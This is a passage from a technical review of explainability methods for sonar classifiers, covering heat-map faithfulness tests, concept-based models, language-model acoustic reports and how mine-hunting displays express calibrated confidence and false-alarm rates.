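Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps, cell by cell, and keeps only the positive part:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

For example, a feature map that responds to shadows might have a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2 in some cell, which contributes 0.6 to the heat map there. A feature map that responds to ripples might have a weight of −0.1 and a value of 3 in another cell. The product is −0.3, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, so the ripples look the same as empty sand on the heat map even though they counted against a mine. To see the evidence for another class, such as "rock", the developer has to compute a second map.

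Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. DenseNet121, a widely used convolutional network, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. When the highlight and shadow of a small contact fall within one cell, the map can't show which of them the classifier relied on.

Score-CAM replaces the gradients with further runs of the network. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, masks the image with it, and weights the feature map by the class score the masked image gets. This takes one run per feature map, and the last layer of DenseNet121 has 1,024 feature maps.

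Integrated gradients gives every pixel a value. It starts from a baseline image, usually black, and changes it in small steps into the real one. Each pixel's value is the difference between its real and baseline brightness, multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The values add up to the difference in score between the two images.

### When hiding a region creates a shadow

A black patch might pass for a dark object in a photograph, but in a sonar image it looks like an acoustic shadow, because black means that no echo came back. In the earlier example, the sonar is 10 metres up and the object is 40 metres away with a 2-metre shadow, so the object is just under half a metre tall. If the software blacks out one metre of sand directly behind the shadow, the shadow becomes 3 metres long and the calculated height rises to 10 × 3 / 43, or about 0.7 metres. If the mine score changes because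 the object now looks taller, the heat map will mark bare sand as important.

Blacking out the real shadow, by contrast, hardly changes the image or the score, because the shadow was already almost black. The map therefore shows the shadow as irrelevant even if the network depends on it. Integrated gradients has the same problem when its baseline is a black image. A completely black pixel has the same brightness in the baseline and the sonar image, so its attribution is always zero.

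Other fills also have problems. By default, the standard LIME software fills each superpixel with its own average colour, which leaves a superpixel inside a shadow dark. Plain grey removes the shadow but lacks the grainy texture of sonar images, so the filled image is unlike those the network was trained on. It is probably better to copy a patch of seabed from the same image at the same range, since texture and brightness change with range. The developer can repeat the test with several patches and distrust any result that depends on which patch is used. In the occlusion example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 is evidence about the shadow only if the fill looked like seabed.

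### Testing a map against the network

A deletion test checks whether the regions a map ranks highest drive the score. The software removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records the score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the score curve. Suppose in the occlusion example one map ranks the shadow first, then the highlight, then the ripples, and the score goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The area, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.43. A map with the reverse ranking might give 0.90, 0.88, 0.52 and 0.25, for an area of about 0.66. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

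Both tests depend on the fill used to replace pixels, so they can repeat the error they are meant to catch. Blacking out a shadow changes the image very little, so a map that correctly ranks the shadow first scores poorly on a deletion test with black fill.

Another test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and makes the map again. This removes what the network learned about mines, so the new map should look very different. If the two maps look similar, they reflect the image more than the network. This is a particular risk in sonar because the boundary between highlight and shadow is often the sharpest edge in the picture. A method that mostly traces edges would outline the object for any network, including a random one.

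A map can therefore look right to a mine hunter and still fail all three tests. A map that passes them can also look wrong, because if a network has learned to recognise the seabed where the mines were recorded, a faithful map will mark the seabed. Some studies score localisation, which is how well a map falls on the object. This measures agreement with what a person would look at, so a faithful map of a faulty network scores badly.

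### LIME maps that miss the mine

Natarajan and Nambiar (2024), in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined four public collections into 2,989 sonar images of fish, ships, seafloor, mines, planes and people. They trained 44 classifiers, using eleven network designs and different ways of sampling and balancing the data. They then applied LIME to the one they chose, a DenseNet121 that classified 98.21% of test images correctly.

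LIME divided one image of a plane into 186 superpixels, made 300 altered copies, and displayed the ten most important regions, which covered the tail, the head and parts of the wings. Natarajan and Nambiar concluded that the shadow did not contribute to the label. However, the map would also omit a shadow region ranked eleventh. They do not list the fill among their settings, and LIME could hardly have detected the shadow's influence if they used the default. Chance could also strongly affect estimates of 186 weights from 300 copies.

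The network classified every mine in the test set correctly, but the LIME mask for a mine did not match the object. Masks for a fish and a person did not match either. Natarajan and Nambiar attribute this to poor or scarce training images. The masks may also have been accurate, if the network was using something other than the mine. All 167 mine images came from one collection and all 1,334 fish images from another, so the network could have separated these classes by differences between the collections. Hiding the mine and checking whether the score changed would have helped show whether the mask or the classifier was at fault.

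The test scores can't establish what the classifier relied on, because they may be too high. To balance the classes, Natarajan and Nambiar rotated, cropped and otherwise altered 34 images of people and 167 of mines to produce 498 of each. They did this before separating the training images from the test images, so versions of the same picture could end up in both sets.

In *Explainable Systematic Analysis for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Walker, Peeples and colleagues (2021) used LIME to see what changed when they adapted a network trained on ordinary photographs to sonar. The network classified sonar images of the seafloor as flat, rocky, rippled or cratered. They used one dataset of 118 images from several sites and another of 2,962 small image pieces from a single site. Retraining the whole network on the several-site images raised accuracy from about 70% to 82% with one type of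 final classifier. LIME marked larger patches of sand ripple after retraining than before.

On the single-site images, the LIME map also covered more of the ripples after retraining, but accuracy with balanced training data rose by only 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the final classifier, and varied by several points between test runs. Walker and colleagues judged the maps by eye and showed one rippled image from each dataset. Their networks' hit rate for craters stayed below 14%, a weakness that could not be seen from the good maps of ripples.

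### Which method suits sonar?

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes a comparison of several post-hoc methods on convolutional networks that classify SAS images for mine hunting. Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Explainable AI Methods for Underwater Mine Warfare*. Basha and Nambiar (2025) summarise what is probably this work in their review of earlier research in *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image classification*. By their account, methods that alter the image did better on greyscale sonar data than methods that trace the score back through the network, and gave maps consistent with how operators reason. That consistency is welcome, but it isn't evidence that the maps faithfully show what the classifier relied on.

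A master's thesis, *Can we trust this prediction?* (Van Looy, 2025), reached a different ranking after comparing LIME, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on side-scan sonar images of mine-like contacts and harmless objects. The thesis, examined at Ghent University and listed by Belgium's Royal Military Academy, used 20 representative images and two convolutional networks, one clearly more accurate than the other. Van Looy measured faithfulness with insertion and deletion tests, and focus with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a map spreads importance evenly and approaches one when importance is concentrated in a few pixels. He also checked whether the methods agreed with one another.

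According to the abstract, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM gave clearer and better-placed maps than LIME, and all three methods gave more faithful and focused maps for the better network. Maps may therefore be least reliable for the least reliable classifiers, which would make it harder to use them to catch a weak one. But this second result comes from only two networks, and a focused map is not necessarily correct.

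The two rankings may differ because of the type of sonar, the networks or the measures. Score-CAM also makes the approaches harder to rank, because it alters the image, as LIME does, but takes its masks from inside the network. In *Evaluation of Explanations for Object Detection Using Transformers with Sonar Data*, Manss and Elmihoub (2025) tested two methods on transformers, a newer type of network, with one forward-looking and one side-scan dataset. They scored the maps for faithfulness and localisation, and concluded that good explanations need more than one method. For now, a developer would be sensible to run several methods, test each with a suitable fill, and look most closely at the images where the methods disagree.

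### How developers use maps to find faults

Developers can use an imperfect heat map because they can investigate further. If the maps for many mine images highlight the same kind of sand, a developer can test the network on mines from another site, change the training images and retrain it. The Royal Military Academy's *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users* (2024) describes using heat maps, also called saliency maps, to find biases in both the data and the models that divide SAS images into seabed types.

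Basha and Nambiar tried to remove such a bias. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on real and simulated images of ships, planes, mines, people and seafloor, about 2,500 in total. LIME maps suggested that it relied heavily on the seafloor. They then retrained it with images in sets of three: an object, another object of the same class, and an empty seafloor. The training added a penalty:

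max(0, d(object, same class)² − d(object, seafloor)² + α)

Here d is the distance between two images in the network's internal representation. The penalty is zero when the squared distance to the seafloor image is larger than the squared distance to the same-class image by at least the margin α.

Accuracy was 0.99 before and after. The network recognised 83 of 84 planes instead of 81, and new LIME maps fell more closely on the objects. If the original network relied on the seafloor, the maps showed a fault that was not apparent from the test score. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the unchanged accuracy can't show whether the network would now do better on an unfamiliar seabed. Basha and Nambiar also subtract the new map from the old one and treat the difference as what the network has forgotten. LIME chooses its copies at random, so maps from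 two runs on an unchanged network can also differ, and a fair comparison would need to subtract that variation.

In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Explainability for ML-based Object Detection*, Yöndem, Tavakoli Kolagari and Schlereth-Groh used maps of the image areas that influenced a detector to improve simulated sonar images for detecting drowning victims. They trained two versions of YOLO, a fast object detector, on real side-scan images, simulated images or both, and tested them on 125 real images. They made the maps with D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records which areas are visible when the detector still finds the same object in the same place. They used 5,000 random masks, each a 16 × 16 grid with about half its cells hidden.

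From a few maps, the researchers judged that the detector trained on real images relied on shadows, and the one trained on simulated images relied more on bright reflections. Standard D-RISE hides cells by darkening them, which changes little inside an already dark shadow, so it can barely register whether the detector relied on that area. The maps may have picked up the shadow's edge instead, where the mask also darkened the sand beside it.

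Yöndem and colleagues concluded that the simulated reflections were too bright. They halved the amount by which any pixel exceeded a brightness of 100, so that 250 became 175, and retrained the detectors. In the results below, precision is the share of reported people who were really there, and recall, or hit rate, is the share of people present whom the detectors found.

| Detector | Training images | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
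|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Simulated | 0.878 | 0.788 | 0.704 | 0.592 |
| YOLOv8 | Real and simulated | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.799 | 0.823 |
| YOLOv11 | Simulated | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| YOLOv11 | Real and simulated | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.816 | 0.921 |

The maps gave the researchers a reasonable idea to test, but the results were mixed. The new detectors' recall rose when the training set included real images and fell when it didn't, so the figures don't support the paper's description of them as better on all metrics. If excessive brightness had been the main difference between simulated and real images, the detectors trained only on simulated images should have gained the most.

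### What changes when an operator sees the map

An operator has one contact to judge and can't retrain the network. If a heat map marks sand next to the contact, the operator can't tell whether the network is relying on the sand or the map is wrong. If it marks the shadow, the operator was probably already looking there and still doesn't know whether the shadow's length or outline mattered. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* reports that heat maps slowed operators down without improving their classifications, although half of the operators saw some use in them.

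Operators also need to recognise the sonar image under the coloured map. In *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery* (2024), El-Mihoub, El Gadi and colleagues argue that an explanation has to match both what the model detects and what the user can see. They recommend first processing raw sonar images, which can be unreadable to the naked eye, partly so that the user and the detector work from the same picture. If the network classified the raw image, showing the map on a cleaned-up version would be risky, because the network may have used something that the cleaning removed.

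Speed limits the choice of method. For the plane image, Natarajan and Nambiar report a total run time of about 150 seconds, including 17 seconds for sampling. In a separate timing comparison, two versions of LIME took 14 to 19 seconds with 300 altered copies and five or six seconds with 100, but using fewer copies makes the weights less stable. Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it could more easily produce explanations as fast as an operator needs them.

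A detector's heat map normally explains only what the detector has reported. In one of Yöndem and colleagues' examples, the detector trained on both real and simulated images missed the person, so D-RISE had no detection to explain and produced no map. A mine hunter whose software missed a mine would also get no map. If an unmarked part of the image looks suspicious, the display could let the mine hunter select that patch, run a classifier on it, and see the mine score and the map for "mine" even when the score is low.

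## How can a model state its acoustic evidence in an analyst's terms?

A heat map shows which parts of a spectrogram influenced the model's answer, but the analyst still has to work out what they mean. A claim such as "five blades at 120 turns a minute" is more useful, because the analyst can check it against the recording. Models can already produce claims like this, but showing that a model's answer depends on them is much harder.

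### Checking a claim about a propeller

At 120 turns a minute, the shaft rate is 2 Hz, and five blades give a blade rate of 5 × 2 = 10 Hz. To check the claim, the analyst looks on the DEMON display for lines at 2 Hz and 10 Hz, and for harmonics of the blade rate at 20 Hz and 30 Hz. Four blades at the same speed would give a blade rate of 8 Hz.

| Propeller | Shaft rate | Blade rate | Harmonics of the blade rate |
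|---|---|---|---|
| Five blades, 120 turns a minute | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz, 30 Hz |
| Four blades, 120 turns a minute | 2 Hz | 8 Hz | 16 Hz, 24 Hz |
| Four blades, 150 turns a minute | 2.5 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz, 30 Hz |

An analyst can't determine the number of blades from one line. A line at 8 Hz could be the blade rate of a four-bladed propeller or just the fourth harmonic of a 2 Hz shaft rate, so the analyst has to compare its strength with that of the line at 10 Hz. A line at 10 Hz fits both five blades at 120 turns a minute and four blades at 150, so the analyst has to distinguish a shaft rate of 2 Hz from one of 2.5 Hz. The smallest frequency difference a spectrum can show is roughly one divided by the length of the recording, so this takes at least two seconds of sound, and much longer if the lines are faint.

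Engines, pumps and generators also produce tones. For an electric motor, *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* predicts the main tone by multiplying the rotation rate by the number of magnetic poles, so a 14-pole motor turning at 2 Hz should produce a tone at 28 Hz. A change in shaft speed helps to tell the tones apart. If the shaft speeds up from 2 to 2.2 Hz, the blade rate rises from 10 to 11 Hz and the motor tone from 28 to 30.8 Hz, but the tone from a generator running at constant speed does not change.

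Some tones stay at one frequency while the fainter lines on either side of them, called sidebands, spread apart as the vessel speeds up. The same paper treats such a tone as a fixed tone that the propeller or motor modulates, not as a harmonic of the shaft rate. It attributes a tone to a source with high confidence only if the tone recurs on at least two passes, matches a predicted frequency, and changes with speed as expected. A classifier's report could follow a similar rule and mark an attribution as tentative if the ship stayed at one speed throughout.

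### Heat maps on spectrograms

Xie, Ren and Xu (2024), in *Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning*, applied class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, to a network that classifies ships from spectrograms. Their two maps highlight steady lines at low frequencies and a regular brightening and fading at high frequencies. An analyst looks for much the same things on the LOFAR and DEMON displays. Xu, Jia and Qin (2025), in *Explainable underwater target recognition models*, describe a similar result by Zhu and colleagues, who used separate networks for low and high frequencies. The low-frequency networks focused on lines from the propeller's rotation, and the high-frequency networks focused on the hiss of bubbles forming and collapsing around the blades, known as cavitation.

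Xie and colleagues used what they saw to redesign the classifier. They gave it two versions of each spectrogram, a Mel spectrogram with fine frequency detail at low frequencies and a constant-Q (CQT) spectrogram with fine timing at high frequencies. A separate network summarises each version as 512 numbers. They trained the classifier to label recordings correctly and, through contrastive learning, to make the two summaries of one recording more alike than summaries of different recordings.

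On ShipsEar, the new classifier was right 85.3% of the time. Separately trained networks reached 77.1% with the Mel version and 73.3% with the CQT version, and combining their answers gave 78.7%. On the larger DeepShip collection, the new classifier scored 80.0%, against 78.3% for the combined answers.

These gains are only weak evidence that the maps were right. When Xie and colleagues kept the contrastive training but replaced the Mel version with an ordinary spectrogram, ShipsEar accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 84.5%, so most of the improvement there came from the training method, not from the features the maps had suggested. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 116 half-minute segments, in which case the difference is a single segment. On DeepShip, the same swap lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so the choice of features may have mattered more there.

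The maps also leave the analyst to work out what the highlighted regions mean. An analyst who sees a bright patch near 10 Hz cannot tell whether the network treated the line as a blade rate, or even compared it with a shaft rate. Xu and colleagues relay the criticism that heat maps can show where a model attends but hardly reflect the acoustic laws behind the signal.

### Echoes that physics can explain

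In active sonar, a model's evidence is an echo, which depends on an object's size, shape and material. Kubicek's (2023) dissertation, *Active sonar automatic target recognition using explainable artificial intelligence*, develops features that correspond to known physical effects in echoes, tests them with several kinds of classifier, and then examines the trained classifiers to see which features they used. It covers three experimental datasets and one simulated dataset.

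According to Xu and colleagues, Kubicek linked features to specular reflection, the direct echo from an object's near face, and to Rayleigh waves, which travel around its surface. The method distinguished hollow elastic spheres of four materials. Surface waves can reveal an object's material because their speed depends on it. A Rayleigh wave moves at about 3,000 metres a second on steel and 2,000 on brass. On a solid sphere, the wave sends some sound back to the sonar each time it goes round, so the time between returns is the sphere's circumference divided by the wave's speed. For a sphere with a radius of 0.25 metres, that is about 0.52 milliseconds for steel and 0.79 for brass. An operator could check this spacing in the echo, but would also need to know the sphere's size, because a brass sphere with two-thirds the radius would also give 0.52 milliseconds.

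Kubicek, Sen Gupta and Kirsteins applied Grad-CAM to networks trained on simulated echoes and related the highlighted regions to physical effects (*Feature Extraction and Classification of Simulated Monostatic Acoustic Echoes from Spherical Targets*). The networks were most accurate at telling shapes apart and least accurate at identifying the fluid inside a target. An explanation can therefore deserve more trust for one property than for another, even when the network infers both properties from the same echo.

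### A language model that reports shaft and blade rates

*From Signals to Evidence* describes a system that writes out its evidence. An encoder turns eight seconds of sound into numerical features, and a language model turns those features into a report.

The encoder works from three pictures of the sound: a Mel spectrogram, a detailed spectrum of the low-frequency lines, and a DEMON spectrogram. It divides each picture into small patches and keeps the three sets separate at first, so every feature can be traced to one region of one picture. The researchers trained it on four tasks an analyst would recognise: estimating the shaft rate; judging whether that rate is rising, falling or steady; estimating the blade rate; and finding the machinery tones. For each task, the encoder learns how much weight to give each picture. Its features then go to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language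 model that the researchers adapted to write reports in a fixed format.

One such report identifies a ship as the *Oscar Dyson*, at a steady low speed, with a shaft rate of 1.54 Hz, a blade rate of 7.70 Hz, and machinery tones at 120.01 and 239.24 Hz. It gives an estimated signal-to-noise ratio of −4.4 decibels, so the noise has nearly three times the power of the ship's sound. An analyst can check the frequencies on the displays and divide 7.70 by 1.54 to get five blades.

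All the recordings were simulated. The researchers modelled four research vessels from public specifications, passed the sound through a model of Korean coastal waters, and added real ocean noise.

| Vessel | Blades | Shaft rate | Basic machinery tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar Dyson | 5 | 1.55–2.25 Hz | 120 and 240 Hz |
| Celtic Explorer | 5 | 2–3 Hz | 50 and 75 Hz |
| G.O. Sars | 4 | 1.8–2.7 Hz | 36 and 60 Hz |
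| Ángeles Alvariño | 5 | 1.8–2.8 Hz | 48 and 96 Hz |

The researchers generated 1,200 ship signals and made 36,000 recordings from them by varying the noise and the sound's path through the water. They kept a tenth of the recordings for the final test. All recordings of one signal stayed in the same set, so the model could not score well by remembering signals from training. But the same four ships appeared in both training and testing.

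| Measure | Noise up to about 3 times the ship's power | Noise about 3 to 100 times the ship's power |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ship | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Correct operating state | 96.7% | 95.5% |
| Correct trend in shaft rate | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Average error in mean shaft rate | 0.010 Hz | 0.013 Hz |
| Average error in mean blade rate | 0.060 Hz | 0.063 Hz |
| Average error in machinery tones | 0.911 Hz | 0.930 Hz |

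These errors are small enough for an analyst's purposes. At a shaft rate of 2 Hz, the blade rates of four-bladed and five-bladed propellers differ by 2 Hz, which is more than thirty times the average error.

The identification task was easier than it would be at sea. No two of the ships share a basic machinery tone, so a single clear tone at 50 Hz is enough to identify the *Celtic Explorer*, and only the *G.O. Sars* has four blades. The results show that the system can measure simulated ships well and distinguish the four it has studied, but not how it would handle a fifth ship or a real recording of any of the four.

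Part II of *From Signals to Evidence* extends the approach to detection. The language model compares the hypothesis that a target is present with the hypothesis that there is only noise. It reports a bearing, a range and the spectral lines, with a confidence score for each field.

### Does the ship's name depend on the stated evidence?

*From Signals to Evidence* claims an advantage over post-hoc explanations, because its decision is supposed to follow from the evidence it states. The encoder turns the recording X into features F. The language model combines the features with written background knowledge P to state the evidence E, and takes the decision D from E:

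F = φ(X), E = g(F, P), D = h(E)

The language model predicts each word of the report from both the acoustic features and the words before it, so it can use the features directly when it names the ship, whatever evidence it has stated. Two recordings with the same evidence statement can therefore get different decisions, which would not happen if the last step were literally true.

The order of the report is also a problem. The researchers argue that a fixed order puts the physical evidence before or alongside the decision, but both of their example reports start with the ship's name. A language model generates text from left to right, so the frequencies it reports could depend on the name, but not the other way around. After producing "Oscar Dyson", the model could add tones near 120 and 240 Hz because its training reports paired them with that ship, even if noise had hidden both. The shaft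 rate is more convincing evidence that the model used the audio, because it varies from one recording to the next.

The simulator also mixes tones, rhythmic noise and steady noise in proportions that tend to differ between ships, and the report has no field for this mixture. A model could recognise a ship by the mixture and then list the correct frequencies. In the heavier noise, the encoder's score for finding machinery tones fell from 0.89 to 0.64 (1 is perfect), but the full system identified 97.7% of ships correctly. The system may have used something other than those tones, although small errors in frequency could also be scored as complete misses.

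Another result suggests that an analyst could check the wrong display, confirming a blade rate on the DEMON spectrogram when the model had taken it mainly from the low-frequency lines. The researchers describe the DEMON spectrogram as essential for estimating the blade rate. But in the lighter noise, an encoder that used only the DEMON spectrogram put the blade rate in the correct half-hertz band 70% of the time, compared with 90% for one that used only the line spectrum. The full encoder also gave the line spectrum the most weight for this task.

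The researchers acknowledge that they tested whether the stated evidence is correct, but not whether removing that evidence changes the decision. Their simulator would make such a test straightforward. To check whether the report depends on the sound, they could regenerate one of the *Oscar Dyson* recordings with four blades and everything else unchanged, and see whether the reported blade rate and the ship's name change. They could also check whether the name depends on the report by putting the evidence first, altering a frequency in the text before the model names the ship, and seeing whether the name changes accordingly.

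A decision can follow from its stated evidence and still be wrong. When the interpretable classifier labelled a freighter a fishing vessel, its explanation accurately showed how it had reached that label. True evidence can also support the wrong label. Suppose a report names the *Ángeles Alvariño* and gives a shaft rate of 2.1 Hz and a blade rate of 10.5 Hz. The analyst finds both lines and feels reassured, but the *Oscar Dyson* and the *Celtic Explorer* can produce the same lines.

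On present evidence, written reports of this kind are easier to check than heat maps, but nobody has shown that they are more faithful to how the model reached its answer. Checking is still useful because an analyst who finds no line at 7.70 Hz, where the report cites one, has good reason to doubt the report regardless of how the model works.

### Fluent explanations from models that hardly use the sound

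A navy could give recordings to a general audio-language model, trained on speech, music and everyday sounds, instead of using the special encoder. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models with open weights and no extra training on sonar. The test used 2,600 simulated recordings in 13 classes: three kinds of sonar pulse, five kinds of underwater communication signal, and noise from five kinds of vessel.

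Each model first had to decide whether the sound was a deliberate transmission or noise from a vessel. If it got this right, it chose the exact class and then explained its choice. The models identified between 2.0% and 13.1% of the recordings correctly, while random guessing would get 7.7%. The best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, correctly classified 198 of the 1,000 vessel recordings. But 183 of these were naval vessels, which suggests it chose "naval vessel" for most vessels.

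Sun and colleagues also replaced every recording with silence of the same length and asked the same questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell by 4.7 points, the most of any model. MiDashengLM scored 10.3% with or without the sound. Sound helped Audio-Flamingo-Next mainly on the first, broad question, where it improved accuracy by 29.5 points, compared with only 2.3 points on exact classes.

The explanations could sound competent even when the model chose the wrong class. Sun and colleagues checked whether the words in each explanation suited the class the model had chosen, regardless of whether that class was correct. Gemma-4-12B did best, with suitable wording in 87.6% of its 717 explanations, or about 628. But it identified only 51 recordings correctly in the whole test, so at least 577 of its suitably worded explanations supported a wrong answer.

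*UA-Bench* defines its vessel classes as ranges of simulated properties, so a "fishing vessel" there may not sound like a real one. It also marked any answer other than a single letter as wrong, and Gemma-4-12B failed 1,156 recordings at the first question because it replied that it had received no audio. The models tested were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so larger or specially trained ones may do better. Even then, an analyst could not judge from the wording of an explanation alone whether a model had used the sound.

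### Connecting a network's features to an analyst's concepts

A developer can also look for an analyst's concepts inside the classifier instead of asking a language model for words. Semantic alignment tries to do this by mapping a network's internal features to concepts that people already use. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues discuss it for target recognition in satellite images of aircraft, but do not test it on operators. They argue that operators who are not AI specialists prefer explanations based on concepts to maps of important pixels.

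One method they review is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To apply it to sonar, analysts would first pick out recordings with and without some feature, such as a surging beat. The developer runs both groups through the network and finds the direction v, within one layer's internal values, that best separates them. The next step is to measure how the score for a class, such as "trawler", changes when the internal values a move slightly in that direction:

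S = ∇h(a) · v

Here h(a) is the trawler score and ∇h(a) is its gradient. If S is positive for 80 of 100 trawler recordings, the TCAV result is 0.8, which means a surging beat usually raises the trawler score.

The result depends on the examples. If all the surging recordings came from one noisy harbour, v may represent the harbour's noise instead of the beat. TCAV also tests only the concepts that somebody has labelled. Other methods find recurring patterns automatically, but Stramandinoli and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a person will recognise them. A pattern that an analyst can't recognise would be no easier to check than a heat map.

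### What a model may lose by using only those concepts

A concept bottleneck model is trained to predict concepts from the recording, such as the shaft rate, the number of blades and the machinery tones, and then to choose the class from those predictions alone. The analyst can inspect the predicted concepts and correct them. For the mislabelled freighter, changing the shaft rate from 3 Hz to 1.5 Hz would raise the blade count from three to six and change the classification to merchant ship.

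The list of concepts limits how accurate such a model can be. Suppose it had to distinguish the four simulated research vessels using only shaft rate and number of blades. Five blades at 2.1 Hz fit three of the ships, so it could do little better than guess among them. Adding machinery tones would solve the problem here. With real ships, experts may not be able to name everything that distinguishes one type from another, and a network that isn't limited to the list may use differences they left out.

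Research on bird pictures gives an idea of how much accuracy a classifier can lose when it has only labelled features. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied pictures of 200 species labelled for features such as beak shape and wing colour. Classifiers given only these labels identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept-based models exceed 70%. The labels contain many errors, so classifiers might score above 37.5% with more accurate ones. But a gap this large suggests that the concept-based models also use information the concepts don't express.

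Much of that information came from the wrong part of the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to predicting each concept from a small patch, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wings and tails often relied on the bird's head. In another widely used type of model, hiding a part of the bird hardly changed the scores for concepts about that part. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had already found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that this can happen because a component that predicts a concept may also carry other information, and proposes a training penalty to remove that extra information.

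Sonar developers could easily cause the same problem by taking the number of blades from a ship's specifications and attaching it to every recording of that ship. Many of the bird models learned from similar labels, which were identical for every picture of a species whether or not the feature was visible. When noise hides the blade rate, the sonar model can still get the number right by recognising the ship some other way. An output of "five blades" then means little more than "sounds like this ship", and an analyst who corrects the count may not get a sensible new answer.

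Developers can recover accuracy by giving the second part of the model information beyond the concepts, but the decision then rests partly on information the analyst cannot inspect. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls this extra input a side channel. A sonar display could reduce the problem by showing two labels, one from the full model and one from the concepts alone. If the full model's label was "merchant ship" and the concept-only label was "fishing vessel", the analyst would know that the stated shaft rate and blade count did not account for the full model's answer.

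## How should a display express confidence and the chance of a false alarm?

A mine hunter who sees "mine, 96%" beside a contact will probably assume that 96 out of 100 such contacts are mines. The number often means something else, such as a network's raw output that nobody has checked against what the contacts turned out to be. Even a figure that was accurate in tests can be far too high in a channel where mines are rarer than in the test data.

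### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a survey finds 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are mines, and the ATR software has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The software marks 9 of the 10 mines and 5% of the 990 harmless objects, or about 49. Of these roughly 58 alarms, 9 are mines, so an alarm is right about 15% of the time.

This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a target is present when the software reports one. If p is the share of contacts that are mines, then

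PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The same software gives very different values as mines become more common:

| Mines per 1,000 contacts | Alarms | Mines among the alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 10 | 58 | 9 | 15% |
| 100 | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 500 | 475 | 450 | 95% |

In laboratory experiments, half the images often contain a mine, as in the bottom row. Someone who learned to use the software in such an experiment would expect nearly every alarm to be right. At sea, after dozens of dives prompted by false alarms, the same person might start ignoring alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

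An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance of a mine from 1% to 15% and leaves the team 58 contacts to inspect instead of 1,000. The display could therefore show that about 15 in 100 alarms are mines in waters like these, and that about 1 in 940 unmarked contacts is a mine. This is better than "False-alarm rate: 5%", which many people will read as "95% of alarms are right".

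Nobody knows in advance how many mines are in a channel, so the 15% depends on a guess. The display should show that guess and let the team change it when intelligence suggests more or fewer mines.

### Four numbers for one contact

An average of 15% hides large differences between alarms. Suppose developers had tested the same software on 1,000 identified contacts, including 100 mines, and grouped them by score:

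| Score | Contacts in the test | Mines in the test | Share in the test | Share where 1% of contacts are mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.71 | 75 | 36 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.03 | 865 | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |

The software raises an alarm for the top two groups, which gives the same hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 as before. For a contact in the top row, a display could show any of these:

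- The score, 0.96, which is the network's own output.
- The calibrated probability, 90%, which is the share of test contacts with that score that turned out to be mines.
- The error rates, 0.90 and 0.05, which describe the software's average performance and are the same for every contact.
- The chance that this contact is a mine in this channel, 45%.

The last figure comes from adjusting the odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The odds that any contact was a mine were 1 to 9 in the test and are 1 to 99 in the channel, so they are 11 times lower in the channel. Dividing 9 by 11 gives odds of 0.82 to 1, or 45%.

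The mine hunter needs the 45% figure. If the team has time for only twelve dives, it can inspect the twelve or so contacts in the top group and expect to find five or six mines, compared with about two if it picked twelve alarms at random. The figure doesn't account for information the software didn't use, such as a report of minelaying or a slope that distorts the shadow, so the mine hunter may have good reason to disagree with it.

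### Measuring and correcting calibration

The table above is also a calibration test, because it compares each score with the share of mines found. Developers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. They take the gap between the average score and the actual share in each group, weight it by the number of contacts n in the group, and add up the results:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average score − actual share|

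Here N is the total number of contacts. The result is only about 0.04 because 865 of the contacts are easy, harmless ones with a gap of just 2 percentage points. In the middle group, where the mine hunter most needs help, the score is 23 points too high. Developers should therefore report the gap for each group, especially among the alarms.

A common correction, Platt scaling, converts the score into log-odds s and fits a line:

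corrected log-odds = a × s + b

Developers choose a and b so that the probabilities match the results on identified contacts kept out of training. Here a = 1 and b = −1 work well, turning scores of 0.96, 0.71 and 0.03 into probabilities of about 0.90, 0.47 and 0.01.

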